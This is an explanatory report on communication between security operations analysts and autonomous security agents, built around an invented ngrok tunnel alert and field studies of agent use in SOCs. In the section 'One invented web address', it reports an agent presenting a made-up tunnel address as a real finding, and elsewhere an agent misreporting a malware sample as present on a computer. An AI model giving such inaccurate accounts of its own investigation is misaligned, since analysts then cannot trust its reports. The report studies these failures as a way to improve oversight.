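# Communication between security analysts and autonomous security agents

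## What do people and security agents need to tell each other?

Security analysts and autonomous security agents exchange information to defend a computer network together. Analysts investigate alerts in a security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that monitor an organisation's systems for attacks and respond to them. A security agent is software that chooses its own steps in investigating or countering a threat. Some agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Others are trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to improve a score. The analyst is responsible for the decision on each alert, even when an agent did most of the work.

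Analysts and agents have different information. An agent can search a month of records in minutes, which an analyst may not have time to do. But the analyst may remember what the finance director agreed with a supplier by phone, which the agent has no access to.

### From log entry to verdict

Computers, firewalls and applications write logs, which are running records of activity such as logins, program starts and network connections. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US standards institute NIST, calls any such observable occurrence an event. It reserves "incident" for an occurrence that endangers information or systems without lawful authority, or that breaks the law or security policy. Much of a SOC's work is finding out which events belong to an incident.

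A security information and event management system (SIEM) gathers the logs in one place, where analysts search them with a query language. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), a well-configured SIEM also compares the logs with a baseline of normal activity and applies rules and filters to them. When a rule matches, the SIEM raises an alert, a notice of a possible attack.

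A SIEM covers only the machines that someone has connected to it. The Centre gives the example of an organisation that collects logs from 10 of its 12 directory servers, the machines that manage accounts and permissions, so its SIEM has no record of activity on the other two. A SIEM's rules can also be too insensitive to detect a real attack, or so broad that they fire often on harmless activity and staff grow tired of alerts and miss the one that matters. Over-broad rules are more common, because security teams tend to collect too much data.

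Triage is the first examination of an alert. It ends when the analyst closes the alert or escalates it, which means passing it on for further investigation, usually to a more experienced colleague. Nelson and colleagues instead use "escalation" for adding resources or time to a response, and "elevation" for bringing in higher management. The verdict is the judgement that the alert is malicious, benign or uncertain.

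*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian et al., 2026) describes SOCs that process tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction are confirmed compromises. Many of the rest are what the paper calls benign triggers, where the rule has correctly matched a suspicious pattern but the activity is legitimate in that organisation. Only a check of local circumstances can show this. A needless escalation during triage takes up a colleague's time, but a missed attack (a real attack judged benign) is more serious because the closed alert may get no further review and the attack can continue.

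After a malicious verdict, the next step is containment, which means limiting the attack, for example by isolating a computer from the network or disabling an account. Many organisations automate part of this with a security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platform. A SOAR runs playbooks, which are procedures that staff wrote in advance for each type of alert, such as looking up the address, opening a ticket and quarantining the machine. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a badly configured SOAR can mistake regular behaviour for an incident, isolate the system concerned and disrupt the organisation's services.

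An agent chooses each step based on the last result, which suits the way investigations unfold, whereas a playbook follows the branches its author foresaw. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, built an agent for a university SOC after two of them had worked there as analysts. In the usual investigation they describe, the analyst first checks an outside address against threat-intelligence services, which collect information about known attacks, then searches the SIEM for the internal address that contacted it. Another tool shows which device held that internal address at the time, and a last one shows whose device it is. Analysts did all this by copying values between browser tabs, and the judgement that closed the ticket took a small fraction of the total time. The agent now does the copying, and the analyst still makes the judgement.

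That freedom creates a need for communication that hardly exists with a playbook, which staff can read before it runs. Nobody can read an agent's investigation in advance, so the analyst has to find out during or after it what the agent looked at, what it left out and why it stopped.

### An alert on FIN-07

In an invented example, a program called ngrok starts at 21:40 on a Thursday on FIN-07, a Windows computer in the finance department of a manufacturing company. It opens an encrypted connection to a tunnelling service on the internet. This matches a rule, so the SIEM raises an alert, and a security agent has to decide whether the activity is an attack. An analyst on the evening shift is accountable for the agent's verdict.

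Tunnelling means wrapping one kind of network traffic inside another. MITRE ATT&CK's *Protocol Tunneling* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods that the US not-for-profit company MITRE maintains, gives the example of arbitrary data travelling inside an encrypted remote-login connection. The catalogue's entry on the program ngrok, MITRE ATT&CK's *ngrok* (2023), classes it as a legitimate tool that makes a machine behind a firewall reachable from outside. It also lists groups that have used ngrok in their operations, including Scattered Spider, OilRig and, against Ukrainian victims, Ember Bear. Because the program has both legitimate and malicious uses, its name alone does little to show whether a particular use is an attack.

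The alert does not settle much more either. Elastic, a security company, publishes a rule called *Potential Protocol Tunneling via Cloudflared* for a similar program. The rule fires when a Windows machine starts Cloudflare's tunnelling client with the word "tunnel" in the command. It recognises the client by its name, original file name or digital signature, so renaming the file does not hide it. The rule does not check whether anyone authorised the use. Elastic notes that legitimate development work may trigger it, and advises isolating the machine if the SOC confirms that the use is unauthorised.

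Permission is a matter of threat context, the local and outside knowledge that an analyst needs to interpret an alert. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022) divides what a SOC should know into five areas: the organisation's mission, its legal obligations, its technology and data, the normal behaviour of its users, and the threats it is likely to face. On FIN-07 the analyst knows something in each:

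- The computer prepares the payroll, which must reach the bank by noon on Friday.
- It holds employees' bank details, so a leak might oblige the company to notify a regulator.
- The company is replacing its payroll software, and a contractor is working on FIN-07 remotely this week. The analyst heard this at the shift handover, and nobody wrote it down.
- The clerk who uses the computer normally leaves at five.
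- Criminals have broken into two other firms in the same trade this year.

The agent has records showing that ngrok started under the clerk's account, from a file that arrived eleven minutes earlier. The tunnel is still open, and 40 megabytes have gone out through it. No other computer in the company has contacted the service in the past 30 days. The change calendar, where the IT department enters planned work, lists no work for FIN-07. The agent also has the history of its own investigation, including the searches that failed or found nothing.

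Some facts are unavailable to both the analyst and the agent. Neither knows whether the person at the far end of the tunnel is the contractor or somebody with the clerk's password. Neither knows whether the contractor's permission covers ngrok or only the company's own remote-access service. Encryption hides what the 40 megabytes contained. The new payroll server does not yet send its logs to the SIEM, so a search cannot show whether anyone has moved from FIN-07 to that server. The existing logs may also be incomplete, because some attackers alter or delete them, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre points out.

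The sensible verdict seems to be "malicious" based on the records alone and "benign" based on the shift handover alone. Taken together, they support a verdict of "uncertain", and the useful next step is to call the contractor and ask, which neither set of facts suggests by itself.

### Endsley's three levels

Researchers who study how people work with complex machines call this kind of understanding situation awareness. In 1995, Mica Endsley described it as "a state of knowledge" about a dynamic environment and divided it into three levels. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) summarises these levels as perception, comprehension and projection.

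Perception is noticing the basic elements of the situation, which here are the start of ngrok at 21:40, the clerk's account and the open tunnel. Comprehension is understanding what those elements mean together. Here, somebody outside the company can reach a payroll computer after its user has gone home and when a contractor may be at work. Projection is working out what is likely to happen next. An intruder could copy the bank details or reach the new server before morning. If the contractor opened the tunnel and the SOC isolates FIN-07, the software change stops halfway and Friday's payroll may be late.

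In Endsley's account, each level builds on the one below it, so an error at the lowest level leads to errors at the higher ones. An analyst who has not noticed that the payroll server's logs are missing will take the lack of alerts as a sign that the server is safe, and will expect no trouble from it overnight.

### What the agent has to disclose

Endsley's levels concern the situation, but an analyst who shares the work with an agent also has to keep track of the agent. The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model addresses this need. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory developed it for people who supervise robots and planning software. They define agent transparency as how well an interface lets an operator understand the agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. By this definition, an interface might be fairly transparent even if nobody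 can follow the agent's inner workings, provided that what it displays is accurate.

The model has three levels, modelled on Endsley's:

1. The agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. On FIN-07, the agent is searching for other computers that contacted the tunnelling service, and it proposes to isolate FIN-07.
2. The reasoning behind those actions, with the constraints the agent took into account. The program is new to the company, the clerk is normally at home by now, and the change calendar shows no planned work.
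3. The projected outcome, with its likelihood and uncertainty. Isolation would cut the tunnel, along with any legitimate session running through it, and would be no remedy if an intruder had already reached the payroll server.

Unlike Endsley's levels, these need not build on one another. Chen and colleagues note that under time pressure an operator may need only the proposed action and its expected result. If bank details seem to be leaving the company, the analyst can decide whether to isolate the affected system before reading the agent's reasoning.

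The 2014 model's treatment of uncertainty fits a SOC less well. The model attaches uncertainty to projections, because the future is uncertain, but in the FIN-07 case the largest doubt is about the present, because nobody knows who opened the tunnel. A later display from the same laboratory, for a robot that carries an infantry squad's supplies, also marked uncertainty about what the robot had sensed, which is closer to what an analyst needs.

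Chen and colleagues argue that transparency should lower an operator's trust in an agent when it shows that the agent is unreliable. Transparency is meant to help people accept the agent's proposals when they are right and override them when they are wrong. Their laboratory later tested this effect in simulated military missions.

### Why transparency runs both ways

In the original model, information flows from the agent to the person. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, revised it so that each side tells the other its goals, reasoning and projections. To intervene usefully, a person needs to know the agent's plan and the reasons for it, and to improve that plan, the agent needs to know the person's intent, constraints and overall objective.

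Disclosure by one side also prompts disclosure by the other. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues imagine an agent that plans around three constraints, one of which the operator knows to be unimportant. The operator can tell the agent to ignore that constraint, but only if the agent has shown that it is using it. In the FIN-07 case, the agent treats the empty change calendar as a sign of unauthorised activity. The analyst knows that the finance department arranges its own contractors and never uses the calendar, but would not think to mention this unless the agent listed the calendar among its reasons.

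The revision also allows for change over time. A new goal changes which reasons matter and what outcome to expect, and the agent reconsiders its plan when an outcome differs from the projection. If the contractor is due to finish at 22:30, a tunnel still open at 23:00 is evidence that the plan may need to change, but only an agent that was told the finishing time can recognize it.

Communication goes both ways, but the person has more authority than the agent. The revised model gives the person a "privileged loop" into the agent's decisions, through which the person can change the plan, question the reasoning or correct the projection at any moment. Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues (2019), in *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication*, call the human the senior partner, who may change the weight the agent gives to a factor or replace its course of action. They also warn against taking the comparison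 with human teams literally, because agents have trouble anticipating what a partner needs to hear. Partly for that reason, the 2018 model adds information about the team, such as which tasks belong to whom. Without it, an analyst and an agent could each wait for the other to arrange a call to the contractor.

It is less clear how much of this is practical. In *Army scientists improve human-agent teaming by making AI agents more transparent* (2018), a news release from the laboratory, Chen called two-way transparency conceptually straightforward but hard to achieve in real time without overwhelming the person. Communicating in natural language has since become easier. The 2018 article assumed that a chat box would require either extensive operator training or an agent that could read natural language well, and analysts at the university SOC now add context for their agent in ordinary sentences.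 Choosing what to share is harder, because an analyst cannot type in everything there is to know about a company, and few alerts justify reading every search the agent ran.

Most SOC research has covered simpler arrangements. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) distinguishes automation, where software runs by itself, augmentation, where it informs a human decision, and collaboration, where person and software adapt to each other. It found very little collaboration in the literature. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, has a project to build a SOC agent around shared situation awareness between analyst and software. For now, the two-way model is better read as a specification of what analysts and agents should tell each other than as a description of common practice. Applied to FIN-07, it gives the following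 exchange.

| Kind of information | From agent to analyst | From analyst to agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and actions | Searching for other computers that used the service; proposes to isolate FIN-07 | Find out who opened the tunnel; keep the payroll on time |
| Findings and threat context | Ngrok started at 21:40 under the clerk's account, with the log entry and where it came from | A contractor is working on FIN-07 this week; the clerk leaves at five |
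| Reasoning | New program, unusual hour, nothing in the change calendar | Disregard the calendar, which the finance department does not use |
| Limits | No access to the payroll server's logs | Do not isolate a payroll computer without approval |
| Projections | Isolation would cut the tunnel and any legitimate session in it | The contractor should finish by 22:30; the payroll is due at noon on Friday |
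| Uncertainty | The person at the far end is unidentified, and the data sent is unreadable | The contractor's permission may not cover ngrok |
| Division of work | Requests a call to the contractor; continues to watch the tunnel | Will make the call; wants a report at once if more data leaves |

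## How do analysts use agents in working security centres?

Analysts in working SOCs carry out only parts of the ideal exchange set out for FIN-07. They readily use the evidence an agent collects, but they are more selective about its verdicts and seldom tell it anything in return. These findings come mostly from two field studies, one of analysts at a commercial security firm who put questions to a chatbot, and one of analysts at a university who worked with an agent that ran whole investigations.

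### What analysts asked a chatbot

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts typed into OpenAI's GPT-4 over ten months ending in March 2024. The analysts worked for eSentire, a company that monitors its customers' networks around the clock, and all had volunteered to take part. Of the 45, 24 did first-line triage. The model had no access to the internet or the security centre's own systems, so it could explain and write but not investigate. It had only the information that analysts pasted in, and company policy forbade pasting confidential data.

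Three researchers sorted the queries by task. The largest group, 31%, concerned commands. For example, an analyst would paste in a long, cryptic command that a log showed someone had run, and ask what it did. Another 22% asked for help with writing, such as rewording an incident description, and 11% concerned code, scripts and search patterns. Of the 532 conversations with more than one query, 75% had only two or three.

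Lochner and Keplinger (2025), in *Collaborative Intelligence*, used topic-modelling software to analyse ten months of GPT-4 use at a major security provider and found that about 40% of it was attempts to understand complex strings of text. Lochner also co-wrote *LLMs in the SOC*, and the two papers very likely use the same data, so their agreement supports the way the queries were sorted but does not provide evidence from a second workplace.

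Only about 4% of all queries asked for a verdict, in words such as "is it malicious". Among the 950 queries about commands, the share was 3%, and those requests came from seven analysts. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts want evidence and context so they can decide for themselves. They recommend that investigation tools show log excerpts and command traces by default and leave out the label "malicious" or "benign".

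The set-up allows a simpler explanation. GPT-4 could not search the logs, and the analysts could not show it confidential records, so it had little basis for judging whether a command was an attack on a particular customer. An analyst who understood this would ask what the command does, then decide alone whether it was an attack. The 4% is good evidence of how analysts treated a chatbot that could not see the network, but weaker evidence of what they would want from an agent that can search the logs itself.

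Use was also very uneven. One analyst sent roughly 600 queries, while 34 of the 45 analysts were in the group that used the model least. The order of the ten most common tasks stayed the same when the researchers left out the heaviest user. The number of monthly users rose from 4 in May 2023 to 25 in February 2024, although 13 analysts stopped within a month or two. One of them stopped after two wrong answers in a row and another after the model refused a request, but most showed no sign of frustration, and a few other analysts kept using the model after errors. Singh and colleagues classified only the questions, so their data cannot show whether the answers were right or whether the model made anyone's decisions better or faster.

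### An agent built inside a university SOC

The agent that Banstola and colleagues built has access to the SOC's records. Two of the researchers, both doctoral students, joined the university's SOC as analysts and worked regular first-line shifts for about 14 months. Most of their coworkers were also students, employed for 10 to 20 hours a week. The two researchers first used the agent on their own tickets (the SOC's working records of alerts). For the last four months, they offered it to analysts whom the managers considered experienced, because experienced analysts were less likely to overlook a mistake in its output.

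The language model behind the agent investigates step by step until it can write a report in the SOC's usual format. Three parts of the design affect what analyst and agent can tell each other:

- **Read-only tools.** The model can call only a fixed set of functions, such as retrieving a ticket, searching the logs or looking up an address's reputation. None of them changes anything on the network, so a bad run wastes an investigation and does no other damage.
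- **Visible steps.** The interface displays each reasoning step, each tool call and the raw response as the run proceeds, and keeps them afterwards. An analyst can trace a statement in the report back to the search behind it.
- **Editable instructions.** A system prompt, the text of standing instructions that the model receives at the start of a run, sets the order of the work, the point at which to abandon a line of inquiry and the layout of the report. Analysts could write their own versions, give them names and switch between them from one ticket to the next.

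The models ran on a machine inside the SOC, so names and internal addresses never left the university's network.

### What reached the closing report

An analyst closes a ticket by filing a report under their own name, so Banstola and colleagues compared the agent's draft with the filed report on 108 tickets from six analysts, dated from late April to the end of July 2026. Two researchers labelled every pair. After agreeing on the rules, they labelled 78 of the tickets separately and matched on 99% of decisions.

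The analysts kept some or all of the draft's text on 98 tickets (91%). They agreed with its verdict on 72 tickets (67%) and kept its recommendation on 74 (69%). When they dropped a recommendation, they usually cut the sentences that proposed an action, such as blocking an address or isolating a machine, and filed the rest of the draft almost unchanged. In two of these cases, somebody had already taken the action. No analyst added an action that the agent had not proposed.

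The researchers also calculated a "draft reuse" score, which measures how much the wording of the two reports overlaps, regardless of word order. The median was 96.7%. A report that an analyst writes from scratch still scores about 50%, because it includes the same addresses and machine names as the draft. Most tickets scored near one end of the scale or the other, as analysts either kept nearly all of a draft or wrote their own report.

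The figures that Banstola and colleagues give for the verdicts are enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| Agent's draft verdict | Closed as benign | Closed as uncertain | Closed as malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 | 40 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 | 30 |

Of the 36 verdicts that analysts changed, they made 34 less serious and 2 more serious. They accepted all 38 benign verdicts. This may be correct in a SOC where most alerts are harmless, but any attack that the agent missed would be among the benign verdicts they accepted.

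The agent labelled seven tickets "malicious" that the analyst labelled "benign". Banstola and colleagues count one of them as a clear error by the agent. A computer had contacted a harmless website that shows visitors their internet address. Some password-stealing programs also contact this site, and the alert linked to a sample of one such program as documentation. The agent looked up the sample and reported it as though it were on the computer. The researchers regard the other six as judgement calls. In four of these, the firewall had already dropped the incoming traffic, which came from a large cloud company's addresses. The agent gave more weight to the attack pattern in the traffic, while the analyst gave more weight to the firewall having blocked it.

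### Why screenshots made a difference

At first the agent reported its lookups as text. The text was accurate, but the analysts would not accept it, and one of them insisted on repeating every query by hand. In more than four weeks, they used the agent on only three tickets.

The researchers then changed the tools so that each lookup also opened the corresponding web page and took a screenshot of it for the report. Analysts had always attached such screenshots to their own reports. Analysts used the agent more after the first ticket with screenshots on 28 May. They filed at least some of the screenshots on 95 of the next 105 tickets.

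Banstola and colleagues attribute the change to the different sources of the text and the screenshots. A language model generates the text, which can include a made-up result that looks just like a real one. The model they used could not produce images, so a screenshot of a reputation service's page had to come from the page itself. The analyst could check the finding at a glance, without repeating the search, and then use the same screenshot as evidence for whoever reviewed the ticket.

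This explanation is plausible and fits what the analysts said, though the numbers add little support. Median draft reuse rose from 50.0% to 96.7%, but the first figure is based on three tickets, one of which already scored at least 95%. The analysts were also getting used to the agent during those weeks and chose which tickets to give it. The researchers treat the comparison as descriptive. Later changes may also have mattered, since the agent's share of the SOC's tickets rose after a new report layout was introduced in mid-July and averaged 47.9% over the last four weeks of the record.

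A screenshot also proves only that a page displayed something at a certain time. In the case of the password-stealing program, a screenshot of the sample's entry would have been genuine, but the agent's claim about the computer would still have been wrong.

### How analysts steered the agent

Analysts rarely corrected the agent in conversation, although the researchers had expected them to. They intervened after the opening request on only 17 of the 108 tickets. The most common intervention was a demand for raw evidence, on six tickets, followed by a request for another format or length, on five. On four tickets the analyst pointed out a missed step, for instance by asking whether the agent had checked Microsoft Defender, another of the SOC's tools. Analysts supplied local context on only three tickets, in one case telling the agent that addresses under the university's domain were not malicious.

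So the analyst-to-agent half of the two-way model carried very little from ticket to ticket. Conversation did not save many drafts either. Analysts discarded the whole draft on 24% of the tickets where they had intervened and on 7% of the others, probably because they intervened mainly when a draft was already poor.

Analysts put more effort into the standing instructions. They wrote their own for 55 of the tickets, where median draft reuse was 98.2%, compared with 69.8% for the 38 tickets that used the original default. Banstola and colleagues take this as a sign that people trust and use an agent more when they can shape it.

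The gap may have other explanations. Analysts who write instructions are likely to be those who already like the tool. Reuse is also higher when a draft looks like the report the analyst wants to file. For the remaining 15 tickets, the researchers used a revised default that changed the layout of the report but not the investigation, and median reuse was 94.2%. Much of the improvement may therefore come from presentation, which saves analysts work but does not affect whether the verdict is right.

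### The alerts the agent called uncertain

The agent marked 40 tickets "uncertain", and analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of those 26 came from a single detection rule. The rule fires when a computer contacts a web address in the default format of Cloudflare's free tunnels, which is four common words joined by hyphens, followed by Cloudflare's tunnel domain.

This is similar to the alert on FIN-07. A sample ticket that Banstola and colleagues reproduce names BlueAlpha, an attack group that uses such tunnels to control infected machines, and includes a request for the SOC to confirm that the traffic is expected. The agent reported that it had found nothing to show whether it was. The analysts knew that students at the university run their own devices and often set up tunnels, so they closed the tickets.

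The analysts knew the base rate, meaning the share of such alerts that turn out to be attacks in that place. None of the agent's tools could look it up. Banstola and colleagues attribute the agent's hesitation to missing knowledge rather than faulty reasoning, which seems right, because "uncertain" was a fair summary of the evidence it had.

It is harder to say whether the analysts were right. A base rate can justify a different verdict on the same evidence, but it does not show whether a particular alert came from a student's tunnel or an intruder's. The rate also varies by setting. Few payroll clerks run tunnels, so an analyst who brought the university habit of closing these alerts to FIN-07 could dismiss a real attack. As far as the tickets show, the knowledge stayed with the analysts. They resolved the same doubt fifteen times, when a line about student devices in the agent's instructions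 might have dealt with most of those cases.

On 26 tickets, the analyst deleted the agent's stated uncertainty and filed a benign verdict. These are very probably the 26 uncertain alerts that were closed as benign, given the matching count and how the researchers defined the label. An analyst who has resolved a doubt has good reason to remove it from the report, but the deletion looks the same whether the analyst checked with the device's owner or assumed that the tunnel was another student's. Unless the analyst wrote down the reason, a colleague who opens the ticket after a later break-in will see only "benign" and won't know that the search had left the question open.

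### One invented web address

The researchers recorded one case in which the agent made up evidence. The alert was again about the tunnel pattern, and in its draft the agent named a tunnel address as a suspicious indicator. The address had the right form, but it did not appear in the alert or in any search result. Nothing in the draft distinguished it from a real finding, and the analyst discovered the problem only by asking the agent where the address had come from.

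Two other faults were easier to spot because the calls failed with a visible error. The agent once gave an IP address to a tool that accepts only domain names, and once called a tool by a name that did not exist.

Banstola and colleagues see the discovery as evidence that the analysts stayed alert, though it shows this for only one of them. The researchers had the raw search results beside each draft when they labelled the tickets, so the count of one does not depend solely on what analysts noticed, but a researcher could also miss an invention that looks this ordinary. The visible record of searches made it possible to establish that the address had no source, but only after someone became suspicious enough to check.

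### How far the university results reach

The 108 tickets are not a random sample of the SOC's work, because use was voluntary and analysts may have picked alerts that they expected the agent to handle well. Three people contributed 100 of the tickets. All three worked at one university, where student devices make the network unusual. The people who built the agent also labelled the results, and the agent changed during the study.

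The most serious gap is that nobody independent checked the verdicts. The analysts had read the agent's reasoning before they decided, so their agreement is not a reliable test of its accuracy. In another study, Tsegai and colleagues replayed 1,247 alerts from a staged four-day attack to five existing kinds of triage agent, and each missed at least 40.4% of the alerts that belonged to the attack. Their own system, which challenges each proposed verdict before closing an alert, missed 3.1%. Neither rate can be applied to the university's agent, which handled different alerts with different tools, but the large difference between them shows that little can be assumed about the accuracy of an untested agent.

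The evidence on over-reliance is mixed for the same reason. Banstola and colleagues find it reassuring that analysts rejected unverifiable text, changed verdicts and caught errors, but note that the agent had no official approval, so analysts used it at their own risk and had reason to be careful. Towards the end, though, one of the heaviest users told them, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." Only a controlled trial with known answers could show whether such an analyst still notices when the agent is wrong.

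Agents probably save analysts time, but the amount is uncertain. The three main users took a median of 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes to close a ticket, and the researchers put the time saved at 30 to 50%. That figure relies on the analysts' own estimates of how long the work takes by hand.

*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, a February 2026 workshop paper by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, describes an earlier trial that timed eight tickets both by hand and with a previous version of the agent. It reports a saving of about 40%, though the times add up to 105 minutes by hand and 68 with the agent, which is nearer 36%. The saving was 56% when the researcher had already done the ticket by hand, but 4% when the agent went first. Alternating the order partly evens this out, but eight tickets timed by the agent's own builders are weak evidence for any percentage.

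The same paper describes a useful correction. An alert warned of an attempt to smuggle database commands into a web request, and the agent judged it malicious and recommended isolating the server. One of the researchers then told the agent to look at the actual traffic. It found a request for an image file with the word "Reverse" in its name and changed its verdict to a likely false alarm. The researcher knew the agent's weaknesses better than most analysts would.

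### Other workplaces

Experience at a multinational company supports the university findings on local knowledge. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes six months in which two researchers worked in the company's SOC and built tools with its staff. One tool wrote search queries for the SIEM. The first version had learned from the vendor's generic examples and had no convenient way to take in the details of an alert, so it filled in generic or invented values. Analysts were reluctant to use it. They used it more after the researchers added a box for log data and a collection of the analysts' own queries. The SOC's director had to instruct the busy analysts to provide those queries, because writing down what they knew was extra work.

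Analysts at the company treated the output as provisional until they had checked it, much as the university's analysts did with text. Some used the tools only occasionally, but a new recruit reported starting investigations with the tool that suggests an incident's root cause. That habit is riskier in someone with little experience to check the suggestion against. *Non-Disruptive Disruption*, a workshop paper by Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues on the same project, reports that a month after the researchers left, two of three analysts said the tools were still in use. The two SOCs are not fully independent evidence, since Xinming Ou and Daniel Lende took part in the research at both.

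Online discussions give a wider but less reliable view. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 892 Reddit posts about language models in security work, written between December 2022 and September 2025. Among posts that discussed adoption, the share describing active use rose from 27% in the second third of the period to 58% in the last third. People used the models more for scripts, search queries and reports than for triage, which matches how eSentire's analysts used GPT-4. Of the 58 posts that gave an opinion on reliability, 55 were negative.

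Some of the posts contradict the university analysts' experience. One Reddit user complained of spending nearly four times as much effort correcting the model as handling incidents, whereas the university's analysts mostly filed their drafts with little editing. The difference may be due to the tools, or to the fact that the university's analysts could choose not to use the agent when they expected it to do badly. The Reddit user didn't have that choice because the model had replaced the team's SOAR platform.

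A few organisations have gone further than read-only tools. Five posts described agents that handle whole classes of routine work with almost no human involvement, and one writer, who claimed to be a chief information security officer, had a system that isolates computers and disables accounts by itself. Nath and colleagues could not verify anyone's job or employer. Interviews offer firmer evidence of partial automation. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), the security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees reports that a language model there already triages one kind of alert, the "impossible traveller". This alert is triggered when one account logs in from two distant places too quickly for anyone to have made the journey.

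## How can analysts pass on what the agent does not know?

The university's agent lacked one local fact, how common student tunnels are, which an analyst could have added to its instructions in one line. But some local facts are true only for an evening, while others last for years, and a wrong or outdated fact can lead an agent to close an alert about a real attack.

### How one local fact changes a verdict

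Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a base rate can matter. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds of an attack after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the evidence turns up in attacks than in harmless activity. Suppose an unfamiliar program, a late hour and a large upload occur together in 80% of the attacks that raise a tunnel alert, but in 4% of the harmless cases. The ratio is 20, which is fairly strong evidence of an attack.

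Two analysts can reason correctly from the same evidence and reach different verdicts if attacks make up different shares of their alerts. In an invented example, 1 in 1,000 tunnel alerts at the university is an attack, compared with 1 in 20 in the finance department. Evidence that multiplies the odds of an attack by 20 raises them from 1:999 to 20:999 at the university, a probability of about 2%. In the finance department, the same evidence raises them from 1:19 to 20:19, or about 51%.

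Even when the probability of an attack is only 2%, escalating the alert is better than closing it if a missed attack would do more than about 50 times as much harm as a needless escalation. The agent therefore also needs to know how much risk the organisation will accept.

Local knowledge can also change the likelihood ratio. During a week when a contractor works remotely on FIN-07, an unfamiliar program running at a late hour is less surprising. If the same findings would then occur in 40% of harmless cases, the ratio falls to 2 and the probability in the finance department drops from 51% to about 10%. The analyst should count the contractor only once, though, because lowering both the base rate and the ratio for the same reason would make the alert look safer than it is.

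### Five kinds of context

*Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming* (Albanese, Ou and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the context that analysts bring to an alert, including the systems that matter most to the business, the organisation's users and legal duties, scheduled maintenance, and the political or economic situation. Asking how long each fact stays true and who has the authority to change it can help analysts decide how to give it to an agent. The periods below are rough guides.

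| Kind of context | Example on FIN-07 | How long it stays true | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and owner | Prepares the payroll for the finance department | Months or years | The owner or the IT department |
| Planned changes | A contractor is working remotely this week | Hours or days, usually with a known end | Whoever is responsible for the change |
| Normal behaviour | The clerk leaves at five | Weeks or months, until staff or software change | The SOC, after checking recent logs |
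| Current intelligence | Criminals have broken into two similar firms | Days to months | The SOC's threat-intelligence staff |
| Intent and limits | Keep the payroll on time; do not isolate without approval | Intent for one case, limits until someone withdraws them | The analyst on duty for intent; the owner and SOC manager for limits |

Correct intelligence can stop being useful. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026), a study of alert triage at a large company, gives the example of an address whose alerts analysts once had to escalate. After the company blocks the address at the edge of its network, the same alerts may be safe to close.

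Analysts do not have to supply all of this, because some of it is already recorded. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at a European SOC six of its past cases, with about five minutes for each. Many complained of missing information, but nearly everything they asked for, such as a machine's purpose, was in the logs or the asset database. All 12 correctly judged the case of a scheduled scan for security weaknesses, where the database identified the machine that ran the scan.

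An agent with access to the same database as the analyst could look up a computer's purpose and owner itself. The analyst's time is better spent telling the agent facts that no system records, such as what a colleague mentioned at the shift handover.

### Standing instructions and case notes

Standing instructions suit facts that change slowly, because the analyst does not have to repeat them for each alert. However, a mistake in an instruction affects every later alert.

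Long instructions are harder to check. Chen, Long and Wang compared their system, REFINE, with ACE, an earlier method that keeps adding rules as it learns. ACE's instructions grew to between 18,000 and 58,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. REFINE's instructions stayed below 8,000 tokens, short enough for staff to read and revise.

A case note applies to only one investigation, so it suits the contractor's visit, and a mistake in it affects only that alert. But the note is lost when the case closes, so the night shift may have to work out the same thing again. Analysts at the university rarely gave their agent such notes, although on 12 tickets they filled in missing details by hand in the final report.

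The timing of a note matters too. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed one piece of information from each of 84 office and programming tasks, then supplied it at a set point in the agent's work. On one group of tasks, agents that started without the goal succeeded at least once in three attempts 78% of the time if they received it a tenth of the way through, 44% if they received it halfway, and 40% if they never received it.

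Information about which data to use lost its value more slowly. The success rate was 46% when the agent received it a tenth of the way through the task, 36% at halfway, and 25% at nine-tenths. The rate was 33% when the agent never received it, so receiving it very late was worse than not receiving it at all.

None of these tasks was a security investigation, but the pattern probably carries over. An agent on FIN-07 needs to know early that the aim is to identify the person behind the tunnel, because that determines where it searches. The order not to isolate the computer can come later, as long as it arrives before the agent acts.

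### Questions from the agent

Analysts do not have to guess what context an agent lacks if the agent asks for it. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes a way to train agents to do this. When a tool call fails because a detail is missing, the agent asks the user a specific question and repeats the call with the answer. Training rewards questions that recover the missing information.

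A search that finds nothing is a harder cue to recognize than a failed call, because it produces no error. In the replayed attack described earlier, Tsegai and colleagues looked at investigations in which the agent's searches for surrounding activity returned no records. Four of the five kinds of agent dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts in these investigations. An agent could instead have asked whether the relevant computer sent its logs to the SIEM at all.

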